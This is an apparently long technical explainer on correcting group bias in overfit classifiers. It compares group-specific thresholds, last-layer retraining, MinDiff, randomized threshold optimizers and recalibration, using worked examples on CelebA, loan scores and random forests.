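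When Menon and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the four groups formed reasonably distinct clusters, which suggests that the features still contained enough information to tell them apart. However, the groups' logits were spread around different levels, with a consistent shift between them. The team concluded that the bias can lie entirely in the last layer.

The first correction sets a separate threshold on the logit for each value of the trait, using validation pictures because an overfit network shows no gap between groups on its training pictures. The second correction keeps the features and retrains only the last layer, for example on a subsample with equal-sized groups.

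Both corrections were competitive with methods that change training. After correction, making the model larger could lower the worst-group error, the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues had found with reweighting. Menon and colleagues rightly limit this conclusion to "certain settings".

The linear model of Sagawa and colleagues gives a reason why the shift can be so regular. Applied to hair colour, the logit is

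logit = a × (evidence of blond hair) + b × (evidence of being a woman) + memorised part

The memorised part fits individual training pictures and has almost no effect on new ones. The second term is nearly the same for every man, so it lowers all men's logits by about the same amount. If that amount is 3, a cut-off of −3 for men cancels it. How well the scores separate men by hair colour then depends on the first term, however strongly the network relied on the shortcut.

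Sagawa and colleagues measured errors only at the usual cut-off. At that cut-off, a network that ranks pictures of men well but scores them too low can have the same high error as one that cannot rank them at all. A high worst-group error there is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot recognise blond hair on men.

### What a threshold cannot repair

If a is close to 0 in the formula, the network has relied almost entirely on sex. All men then have nearly the same logit, so any threshold accepts or rejects blond and dark-haired men alike. Woodworth and colleagues described the same problem in a classifier that used group membership and ignored the informative test.

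Most networks fall between the two extremes, and a formula shows what a threshold can do for them. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, give the error rates for scores that follow a bell curve of the same width in the positive and the negative class. Measured in units of that width, let d be half the distance between the two class averages and b the shift of both averages away from the cut-off. Then

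FNR = Q(d + b)

FPR = Q(d − b)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Moving the threshold changes b and leaves d alone. The two numbers in brackets always add up to 2d, so a threshold can lower one error rate only by raising the other.

In a made-up example with two groups of men, the network misses half of the blond men in each group at the shared cut-off. In the first group, d is 2 and the scores are 2 units too low. In the second, d is 0.5 and the scores are 0.5 units too low.

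| | Scores shifted (d = 2) | Poor ranking (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within the group | 0.998 | 0.760 |
| FNR at the shared cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| FPR at the shared cut-off | 0.003% | 15.9% |
| FNR after lowering the cut-off | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| FPR after lowering the cut-off | 2.3% | 84.1% |

A lower cut-off nearly solves the problem in the first group. In the second, it reaches the same FNR only by calling 84% of the dark-haired men blond. Both results would satisfy equal opportunity, which considers only truly positive cases. The best balanced cut-off in the second group gives an error rate of 30.9% for both blond and dark-haired men, and lowering both error rates further requires better scores.

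As with the chest X-rays, the AUC within each group can tell these two cases apart before anyone chooses a threshold.

### MinDiff and thresholds on the same networks

Veldanda and colleagues provide the most direct test of thresholding on overfit networks, because they applied thresholds to models of many sizes, with and without a fairness penalty. The penalty, MinDiff, is part of Google's TensorFlow toolkit for responsible AI. On CelebA, it increases the loss by λ times the distance between the score distributions of blond men and blond women.

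The experiments used an 18-layer network with widths from 1 to 64 channels, and every result is an average over ten runs. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest penalty (λ = 1.5) at the usual cut-off, for one width below the interpolation threshold of 11 channels and two above it.

| Width | Error, ordinary | FNR gap, ordinary | Error, MinDiff | FNR gap, MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
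| 5 | 4.74% | 48.8 points | 5.47% | 37.1 points |
| 19 | 5.36% | 44.0 points | 5.45% | 41.3 points |
| 64 | 4.99% | 42.5 points | 5.40% | 41.6 points |

MinDiff narrowed the gap by almost 12 points in the small network but by only about 1 point in the largest one, which is well within the variation between runs. An over-parameterised network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and from then on the penalty had nothing to reduce.

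The team then set separate thresholds for men and women. They searched a grid of threshold pairs on the validation images and, among the pairs with an FNR gap of at most 10 points, kept the one with the lowest error. The next table gives the test error with these thresholds.

| Training before the thresholds | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
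| MinDiff, mild weight decay | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

For the ordinary network of width 64, thresholds cut the permitted gap from 42.5 points to 10 and raised the error from 4.99% to 5.76%, or about 154 more mistakes on the 19,962 test pictures. The test set contains only about 180 blond men, so if the whole correction came from lowering the men's cut-off, the network would recognise about 58 more of them and wrongly call about 210 other men blond. The new false alarms outnumber the newly recognised blond men because dark-haired men are far more common. The correction could still be well worth making in a task where missing a positive case does more harm than a false alarm.

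Adding MinDiff to the thresholds made the largest network slightly worse, at 6.07%. MinDiff helped only when combined with a method that kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. One such method, early stopping, ends training once the loss on validation pictures starts to rise. Another, flooding, sets a minimum for the ordinary training loss, here 0.1. Whenever the loss falls below this level, the training step reverses direction and raises it again, so the network never reaches zero loss and the MinDiff penalty keeps having an effect.

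With either method, the corrected error at width 64 was about 4.7%, lower than the 4.99% that the ordinary network had achieved without any fairness requirement. The search had already found the best pair of thresholds for the ordinary network on the validation pictures, so the remaining improvement of about 1.1 points must come from scores that rank the pictures better. The CelebA comparison pairs every one of these methods with MinDiff, so it does not separate the penalty's contribution to the gain from that of the reduced overfitting.

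These combinations also need careful tuning. Stopping training according to the total loss, which includes the penalty, raised the corrected error at width 64 from 4.70% to 6.80%. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 6.57%. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked best, and flooding helped only a little. Smaller training batches helped only near the interpolation threshold. Separate cut-offs on the ordinary network avoid this tuning, but they depend on the roughly 180 blond men in the validation set, which is enough to estimate the men's FNR only to within several points.

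### Whether size itself does harm

The results of Sagawa and colleagues do not justify avoiding large models, because size was harmful mainly when combined with reweighting. Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training with several families of image and language networks of varying depth and width, and found that larger models never had a clearly higher worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Size also helped pretrained models on MultiNLI, a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It made little difference on CelebA, or for networks that started from random weights.

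The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, because both found that ordinary training leaves a high worst-group error. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, models trained this way classified only 39% of the worst group correctly on Waterbirds and 58% on CelebA, whereas GroupDRO had reached 85% and 88% in earlier work. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training is already so low that it has little room to fall further with a larger network.

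Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) add theoretical support in *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* They analysed models built on random features that predict a number instead of a class, and assumed that the features follow the same distribution in both groups but relate to the outcome differently. They proved that, in the limit where the data and the model grow together, increasing the model's size beyond the interpolation threshold does not increase the minority group's error.

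The result does not carry over to classification. In a 2022 version of the paper, Maity, Roy and colleagues simulated a classifier and found that the effect of model size depended on how similar the relationship between features and outcome was in the two groups, measured as the angle between two vectors of coefficients. Larger models helped the minority when the angle was below 90 degrees and hurt it when the angle was larger. At large angles, the features that indicate a positive case in the majority tend to indicate a negative one in the minority. A model fitted mainly to the majority then ranks the minority partly backwards, which no cut-off can correct. Maity and colleagues also warn against increasing model size to help minority groups, since subsampling and GroupDRO are far more effective.

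Later experiments suggest that larger networks do better on the worst group when the classes are balanced. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, increasing network size improved accuracy on the worst group by up to 12 points, even among networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size had no effect or reduced that accuracy. Balancing the classes requires only the class labels, so it can be done even when nobody has recorded the sensitive trait.

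On CelebA, the best way to balance the classes was to discard pictures of people who aren't blond until the two classes were the same size. This keeps every blond man, raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, and gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. Two alternatives keep all the pictures and either show the blond ones more often or multiply their loss. Both worked at first, but their worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted to the few blond men, whose pictures came up repeatedly. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds did harm because it also removed most of the few landbirds on water.

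### Retraining the last layer

The second correction that Menon and colleagues proposed, last-layer retraining, has since become its own area of research. It starts with a network trained in the ordinary way, discards the weights of the final layer and fits new ones to held-out data. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out data contain equal numbers from every group. Retraining only the last layer takes a small fraction of the computing time needed to retrain the whole network.

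Some researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the features of all the training pictures in a class converge on the class average while those of new pictures stay spread out. They saw no strong sign of it on four datasets, even after training for more than three times as long as usual.

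They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and the held-out data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, and it tended to do harm when the held-out data were less balanced. This explains the earlier gain on Waterbirds, where the researchers had retrained on validation pictures, which are more balanced than the training set. Another method, which gives more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong, also amounts to balancing, since these examples come mostly from the minority.

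Retraining the last layer can change the ranking within a group by reducing the influence of sex and increasing that of hair, whereas a group threshold only adds the same constant to every logit in the group. Hill and colleagues note that retraining works only if the network has learned features of the target as well as of the shortcut. If the features do not distinguish blond men from other men, retraining fails for the same reason as a threshold.

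The greater flexibility requires more data. The last layer of the image network they used has about 2,000 weights for each class, while a threshold is a single number for each group. Stromberg and colleagues worked out what this costs when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of held-out records. They asked how much extra weight the rarer class should receive to make the two classes' error rates equal. The usual answer is the ratio of the class sizes, r. With p as the share of the rarer class and δ as the number of features divided by the number of records, their answer for a squared loss is

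weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the records (p = 0.2) and there is one feature for every five records (δ = 0.2), r is 4 and the right weight is 7. If δ is 2p or more, no finite weight equalises the error rates. In tests on CelebA pictures labelled by whether the hair is straight, a larger weight was also needed when there were fewer records.

Their formulas can also be used to compare retraining with moving a threshold. The table uses the same example, with the two classes far enough apart that a rule built with exact knowledge of them would misclassify 2.3% of each.

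| Last layer fitted to unbalanced records | Error, rarer class | Error, common class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Common class cut to the size of the rarer one | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Rarer class weighted by 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| No weighting, threshold moved afterwards | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Moving the threshold gives the lowest equal error rates because the unweighted fit uses the records most efficiently to rank the cases, and the threshold then removes the bias towards the common class. However, the example favours thresholds because its two classes differ only in their averages, it has no shortcut feature, and the figures assume that the right threshold is known exactly. In CelebA, a network that relies on sex may also rank the men's pictures badly, and retraining on balanced data can then correct an error that would remain at any threshold.

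Unlike separate thresholds, deep feature reweighting applies the same rule to everyone, so it needs group labels for the held-out examples but not for new people.

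## Facial attribute prediction when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1

A group threshold changes the decision only for people whose scores lie between the old cut-off and the new one. A deep network often gives almost everybody a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves hardly anyone in between. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic designed a post-processing method for this situation and tested it on photographs of faces.

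### Why networks give extreme scores

Training a classifier usually means minimising the log loss, which is −log(s) for a truly positive record with score s. A logit of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the logit to 4 raises the score to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Once the last layer classifies every training record correctly, multiplying its weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every record without changing any decision. No finite weight size therefore minimises the loss, and the weights keep growing as training continues. This also pushes the scores of new records towards 0 or 1. A doubtful case with a logit of 0.5 has a score of 0.62, but if the weights become ten times as large, its score rises to 0.993 with no added evidence that the record is positive.

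Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied linear classifiers that separate the two classes of training records perfectly, as the last layer of an overfit network does. On new records, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. On the training records, the same curves appear, but without the part that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. The records that would fall in that part all sit at a fixed distance from the boundary instead. In a simulation with 10,000 records and 4,000 features, this happened to more than half of the rarer class. As a result, there is an empty gap in the training records around the boundary, where many new cases fall.

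The way people train image classifiers makes the problem worse. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), developers of large language models stop training before the held-out loss rises, which keeps the scores roughly calibrated. Developers of image classifiers watch the error rate instead, and often continue while the held-out loss gets worse. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, add that large models trained with one pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated, but tend to lose their calibration when fine-tuned with many passes over a small dataset. The optimiser also matters. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that one called Muon gave almost perfectly calibrated scores on the training data and severely overconfident ones on test data.

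Suppose an overconfident model scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 550 score above 0.999 and 450 below 0.001. In group B, 250 score above 0.999 and 750 below 0.001. Any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 approves 55% of A and 25% of B, so lowering B's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 changes nothing. Lowering it to 0 approves everyone in B.

The lender could still separate the applicants at the top with a cut-off such as 0.99993, as long as the computer has stored enough digits, which it sometimes hasn't. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, every logit above about 17 gives a score of exactly 1, so applicants with logits of 18 and 30 get the same score.

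### A ramp in place of a cut-off

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's Randomized Threshold Optimizer aims for demographic parity. It gives each person a probability h of a positive decision instead of a yes or no.

The method first converts the score to f = 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive decision is correct with probability s and a negative one with probability 1 − s, so f is the expected gain in correct decisions from saying yes. The method then minimises the average of

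(γ/2) × h² − f × h

on the condition that the average of h in every group lies within ε/2 of a common target, ρ. The second term rewards positive decisions for people with high scores. With that term alone, the solution would be a fixed cut-off for each group. The first term, whose weight γ the user chooses, makes certainty slightly expensive and so spreads the decision out.

Like the fee and subsidy described earlier for lending, the condition on the averages acts as a charge, b, on every positive decision in a group, and b is negative in a group that would otherwise receive too few. Each person then contributes (γ/2) × h² − (f − b) × h, which is smallest when

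h = (f − b) / γ

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. Plotted against the score, h is a ramp. It is 0 up to f = b, climbs in a straight line, and reaches 1 at f = b + γ.

In the loan example, let ρ be 50% and γ be 0.2. The charge comes to 0.24 in A and −0.44 in B, which gives these chances of approval:

| Score | f | Chance in A | Chance in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0% | 0% |
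| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

On average, the lender approves 500 people in each group, and accuracy falls from 74% to 72%. With fixed cut-offs, the closest the lender can get to approving 50% of each group is 55% in A and 45% in B.

Finding the charges takes little computation. The program reads one case at a time, raising the group's charge when its approval rate is above the target and lowering it when the rate is below. This step uses scores and groups, not true outcomes. The user needs those only to choose ρ and γ, by comparing a few values on validation data and keeping the most accurate. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tried values of γ from 0.01 to 0.2.

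Their small example of why the decision has to be random, mentioned earlier with the credit scores, also shows how much randomisation helps. The random rule selects 40% of each group and errs on a sixth of all cases. No rule can do better, even without a fairness requirement, because half of the decisions about the people in group B who have a 50% chance are wrong whatever the rule. With fixed cut-offs, the possible selection rates are 0%, 40% and 100% in A and 0%, 57% and 100% in B. The rates match only if the rule selects nobody, which doubles the error to a third, or everybody, which produces even more errors. To make fewer errors with fixed cut-offs, the decision maker has to accept a gap of 17 percentage points between the groups' selection rates.

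The method has two guarantees, but neither is much use in a real application. The first limits the selection gap on new cases. With two groups and 10,000 cases, it allows a gap of up to 39 points with 95% confidence, whereas the gaps in the experiments were 2 points or less. The second is that the error approaches the lowest possible under demographic parity as the sample grows, provided that the scores approach the true probabilities. If the scores are inaccurate, it allows extra error of up to twice the average distance between score and true probability. For a network that gives scores of 0.999 but is right 78% of the time, that is 44 points, so the guarantee is almost useless for an overconfident network.

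### The "attractive" label in CelebA

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic trained four networks to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity photograph "attractive". They chose the task because its results differ by sex, and did not endorse it. The share of photographs labelled "attractive" differs by 33 percentage points between women and men. The networks' predictions widened the difference to between 35 and 43 points.

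The networks were a ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet, each trained from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. The images not used for training were split equally among fitting the correction, choosing its settings and testing. The table compares the Randomized Threshold Optimizer (RTO) with the method of Hardt and colleagues, adapted to demographic parity, and with the reject option classifier, an older method that sets a fixed cut-off for each group by trying 100 values of a single parameter.

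| Network | Gap before | Gap, RTO | Gap, Hardt et al. | Gap, reject option | Accuracy before | Accuracy, RTO | Accuracy, Hardt et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 77.8% | 71.3% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 79.7% | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, from scratch | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 76.9% | 71.8% | 66.4% |
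| MobileNet, pretrained | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 79.3% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

Another fixed rule, shift inference, did much worse and left a gap of 0.38 on the first network. It multiplies each score by a ratio that depends on the group and then rescales the result. If the ratio cuts the odds to a third, a score of 0.6 drops to 0.33 and the decision changes, but a score of 0.999 drops only to 0.997.

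Alabdulmohsin and Lucic conclude that networks like these need random decisions because most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. The table shows only that a coarse search on the score fails, not that every fixed threshold would. The reject option classifier closed the gap on one of the four networks, and on the others it searched only 100 values. If the logits of the pictures differ, as they usually do, a fixed cut-off on the logit can select almost any share of a group.

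The loss of 6.5 points on the first network is modest, given that even a perfect predictor would have to get about 14% of its decisions wrong to reach demographic parity. This is because about 42% of the pictures in CelebA show men, and the share of positive labels differs by 33 points between men and women.

The difference between 71.3% and 65.9% accuracy needs more explanation, since both methods set a threshold for each group and randomise near it. Raising the men's selection rate by 43 points changes 18% of all decisions. Suppose the extra men were picked at random from those the network had rejected, and the network was equally accurate for both sexes. Each change would then lose about 0.56 correct decisions on average, and accuracy would fall to roughly 68%. The RTO reaches 71.3%, so it must have used the order of the scores. The method of Hardt and colleagues reaches only 65.9%, which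 suggests that the Fairlearn version in the experiment made little use of the order. The 5.4-point gap may therefore be due more to the software than to the two methods.

### Larger and better pretrained networks

The team then tested whether the correction reduces performance less on larger models. They ran 768 experiments, combining 16 pretrained networks, 12 tasks and 4 amounts of training data (10%, 20%, 50% and 100%). Seven tasks involved predicting CelebA labels that are not directly about sex, such as "smiling" or "pale skin". The other five involved detecting a chair, car, handbag, skateboard or tennis racket in everyday photographs from COCO. COCO doesn't record people's sex, so the team used pictures whose captions contained either "woman" or "man" but not both.

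The networks were pretrained on three datasets of increasing size: the standard ImageNet, a larger version with 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images. To compare tasks, the team rescaled the errors on each task so that the best network scored 0 and the worst scored 1, then averaged over the tasks.

After the correction, networks with more parameters had lower error. Pretraining on JFT-300M gave the lowest error for each of the four networks available in all three versions. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on increasing portions of the larger ImageNet also lowered its error after correction.

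The rescaled error doesn't show how large the gains were, and it doesn't separate the error added by the fairness correction from the error the network already had. A larger network is usually more accurate before the correction, so it could have lower error afterwards even if the correction added just as much.

Two further limits matter for over-parameterised models. First, all 768 runs used demographic parity as the criterion, so they give no evidence about equal opportunity or equalized odds, where overfitting hides the gaps. Second, the team trained only a linear classifier on top of each pretrained network and kept the other weights fixed. Such a classifier has a few thousand weights, too few to memorise tens of thousands of CelebA pictures. The four networks in the table are closer to the over-parameterised case because the team trained them in full. However, the team stopped training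 when the validation error settled, and the test accuracies don't show how much of the training set the networks had memorised.

### Deciding by lot

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object to the kind of randomisation that Hardt and colleagues use for equalized odds, which gives everyone between a group's two thresholds the same fixed chance of a positive decision. On the TransUnion credit scores, which run from 0 to 100 in their version, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 and one with a score of 25 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the second is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

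They also object that the possible chances differ by race. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can have, and no black applicant can have the white group's 50%. They propose a criterion called equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance available to members of one group be available to members of the others.

Their remedy replaces the fixed chance between the two thresholds with a curve that rises continuously from 0% at the lower threshold to 100% at the upper one. They choose the curve so that its average height between the thresholds equals the old fixed chance. For example, a straight line works if that chance was 50%. They tried four shapes, each with its own thresholds. With these curves, the white applicant who scores 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get the loan as the one who scores 25. Accuracy hardly changed. For white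 applicants, it was 82.42% with the fixed chance and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the curves.

The curves soften the jumps more for some groups than for others. At its steepest, the smoothest curve for white applicants raises the chance of a loan by 2.7 percentage points for each point of credit score. One of the curves for black applicants rises by 42 percentage points per point.

The ramp of Alabdulmohsin and Lucic already addresses much of this objection, because the chance of a positive prediction rises with the score, from 0% to 100% in every group. The steepness depends on γ, and the full rise happens across a tenth of the score scale when γ = 0.2 and across one two-hundredth when γ = 0.01. If a network's scores bunch together more tightly than that, a negligible difference in score can still decide the prediction.

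Neither the ramp nor the curve resolves the complaint that two people with the same score can get different decisions. Xian and Zhao randomise by adding a tiny amount of noise to each score, about one ten-thousandth of its typical size, to break ties. The program draws new noise at every request, so even the same person may get different decisions on different days. They recognise that people may see this as unfair, and suggest leaving out the noise and accepting a small gap between groups.

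Another way out is to draw only once. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) analyses a rule that picks a single random number r between 0 and 1 and says yes to everyone whose chance is at least r. People with the same chance then always get the same decision, and people with similar chances nearly always do. The price is that the groups match only on average over possible draws. Applied to the ramp in the loan example, the rule gives:

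| Value of r | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 55% | 45% |
| Above 0.8 | 30% | 45% |

Both groups average 50% across draws, but they differ by at least 10 points in every draw. A lender that draws once and keeps the result has a fixed rule with that gap.

Fixed cut-offs have the same fault that Small and colleagues find in random ones, since people just above and just below the line get opposite decisions. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies settings where people can change their features to get a better decision, and argues that randomising the threshold can help to treat similar people similarly. It extends the idea to demographic parity by using a separate distribution of thresholds for each group. The strongest objection to lotteries is that they are arbitrary. This objection is weakest where scores are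 tied, because the model has no information for choosing between people, and strongest where the logits differ and a finer cut-off would have worked.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration is the standard repair for overconfident scores. It uses held-out records to find a function that turns each score into the frequency of positive outcomes among people with that score. The simplest version for neural networks is temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same number. If the number is 0.25, logits of 8 and 4 become 2 and 1, and scores of 0.9997 and 0.98 become 0.88 and 0.73. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits whichever non-decreasing function matches the records best. The alternative is to prevent overconfidence during training, but *h-calibration* (2025) notes that this requires retraining the model and tends to lower its accuracy.

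Temperature scaling does not improve fairness on its own. A logit of 0 stays at 0, so nobody's score crosses the usual cut-off of 1/2. If Alabdulmohsin and Lucic had applied it to the ResNet-50, the gap would have stayed at 43 points.

The same reasoning covers any strictly increasing rescaling of one group's scores. It keeps everybody in that group in the same order, so each set of people that some cut-off selected before, another cut-off selects afterwards. The group's ROC curve does not move, and neither do the true and false positive rates that thresholds can reach. (Isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same value, which removes some of the cut-offs.)

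Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that recalibrating scores and moving the cut-off lead to the same decisions if the share of positive outcomes never falls as the score rises. Suppose this condition holds for a lender's overconfident model, and 60% of the applicants it scores at 0.98 repay. If the lender breaks even at 60%, it approves the same people whether it recalibrates the scores and uses a cut-off of 0.6 or keeps the original scores and uses 0.98. Neither method takes less work, because both require the lender to estimate how scores relate to outcomes. If the share sometimes falls as the score rises, recalibration still works, but a single cut-off on the original scores does not.

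This makes the weak guarantee for the Randomized Threshold Optimizer less worrying. For a given target ρ and a narrow ramp, the method selects roughly the top ρ of each group, which depends only on the order of the scores. Overconfidence that preserves this order can make the program search badly, but it doesn't change which people the method should select.

Recalibrating each group separately can change decisions at a shared cut-off, because a logit of 0 may then correspond to a different probability in each group. This gives calibration within groups, which generally conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ, as with the criminal risk scores. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a classifier that reports the same confidence for every case can be perfectly calibrated.

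How well thresholds work therefore depends on how well the scores separate the classes after the best possible recalibration. Berta and colleagues call the loss that remains after this recalibration the refinement error, and found that it reaches its minimum at a different stage of training from the calibration error. Stopping when the ordinary validation loss is lowest is a compromise that minimises neither. They propose stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest and then recalibrating, which gave lower test loss on several kinds of data and model. The same advice should suit anyone who plans to set group thresholds, since thresholds can't improve a poor ranking.

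Perez-Lebel and colleagues attribute part of the refinement error to people who have the same score but different true probabilities. Neither recalibration nor a threshold can separate these people, so the model needs more information about each case.

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, tried to supply that information for deepfake detectors, some of which wrongly flag real pictures of women nearly twice as often as those of men. One of their methods sets a threshold for each demographic group to maximise accuracy in the worst-off group. Another does the same for clusters of similar faces and needs no demographic labels. The third trains a small network on held-out pictures to adjust each logit, using the logit and a 512-number description of the face from a face recognition system. If the adjustment only adds a constant for each kind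 of face, it is equivalent to a set of group thresholds. But it can also differ between two people of the same sex and ethnicity, which can change the order of their scores and so the group's ROC curve.

On OpenForensics, a set of forged pictures, this third method had the highest overall accuracy and the highest accuracy on the worst of 14 groups, with both detectors. It also cut one detector's calibration error by 73%. Brown and Russell still recommend the two threshold methods where running even a small extra network is impractical, and think these methods may work better when new pictures differ greatly from those used for fitting.

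## Random forests and the data on which thresholds are fitted

By default, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer searches each group's ROC curve for the best cut-offs using the same records that trained the model. This usually does little harm with a logistic regression that has a few dozen weights, because it scores those records much as it scores new people. But a model that has memorised its training records scores them very differently from new people. In tables of personal data, such as credit files or school records, models that do this are often random forests.

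### How a forest scores people it has seen

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into smaller and smaller subsets with yes/no questions, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and the forest's score is the share of trees that vote for the positive outcome. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement. According to *Simulation of complex data structures for planning of studies*, such a sample contains about 63.2% of the people, and the program grows the tree as far as possible, usually until a subset may hold a single person. Statisticians call the other 36.8% "out-of-bag" for that tree.

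About 63.2% of the trees have therefore learned any given person's true outcome and repeat it. The rest judge that person as they would judge a stranger. If s is the score that a new person with the same features would get, and y is the true outcome (1 or 0), then roughly

training score = 0.632 × y + 0.368 × s

For the five scores in the loan example, this gives:

| Score of a new applicant | Training score, if the person repaid | Training score, if the person defaulted |
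|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Nobody in the training data scores between 0.33 and 0.67, although a fifth of new applicants score 0.5.

Suppose the lender wants to approve 50% of each group and fits the cut-offs on the training records. In A, the 600 people who repaid have the 600 highest scores, so the lender has to reject some of them, which puts A's cut-off at about 0.82. In B, only 400 people repaid, so the lender also has to approve the 100 highest-scoring defaulters, which puts B's cut-off at about 0.18. If the lender flips a coin for people tied at the cut-off, each group's approval rate on the training records is exactly 50%. Among new applicants, only those in A who score 0.9 are approved, or 30% of the group, while everyone in B who scores 0.3 or more is approved, or 70%. With the shared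 cut-off of 0.6, A's approval rate was 30 points higher than B's, but with the cut-offs fitted to equalise approval rates, B's is 40 points higher than A's.

Memorisation can therefore also prevent group-specific thresholds from achieving demographic parity. The program correctly measures the gap in approval rates on the training records, but it sets the cut-offs using training scores, which are distributed differently from the scores of new applicants. Under equal opportunity, it finds no gap in the training records, and a shared cut-off of 0.6 leaves the 25.4-point difference in TPR among new applicants.

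Real forests show the same gap between training records and new ones. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest of 15,000 trees had an AUC of 0.94 on its own training records. When each patient's score came only from trees trained without that patient's record, the AUC was 0.60. The researchers chose their cut-off, 0.23, from these out-of-bag scores.

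### ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer on a wider range of data than most studies do. The eight evaluations use COMPAS, census income records, consumer loans, agricultural loans, the MEPS health survey, the maths results of 395 school pupils, and law school records, which are used in two evaluations. Narla is an independent researcher and wrote the manuscript in September 2026 for submission to the journal JASIST.

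Narla trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models with default settings. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The random forest went through the fairness step in only five of the eight evaluations, which leaves 21 combinations of model and data. In this step, ThresholdOptimizer fitted thresholds on the training records to maximise balanced accuracy under demographic parity and, separately, under equalized odds.

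The results depended on the size of the initial gap in selection rates. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. One of the five failures among the 14 was the random forest on the pupils' data. The thresholds also failed on the random forest for the health survey, where the gap started between 0.05 and 0.2. Both forests had almost memorised their training records, so Narla repeated the test with a quarter of the training split set aside for fitting the thresholds.

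| Random forest | Training accuracy | Gap before | Gap, thresholds from training records | Gap, thresholds from held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1.000 | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Health survey | 0.996 | 0.089 | 0.253 | 0.037 |

The health survey is the stronger evidence because it has 15,830 records, so chance can move a selection rate by only one or two percentage points. The pupils' figures are much less certain. If a fifth of the 395 pupils were in the test set, as in Narla's COMPAS data, it contained about 40 of each sex, and the standard error of the gap is about 11 percentage points. A gap of 0.007 is then partly luck, because thresholds fitted on about 80 pupils cannot be that precise.

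For logistic regression and gradient boosting, thresholds fitted on training records narrowed the gap more than those fitted on held-out records in all four comparisons. These models had memorised less, and holding out a quarter of the records left fewer for training.

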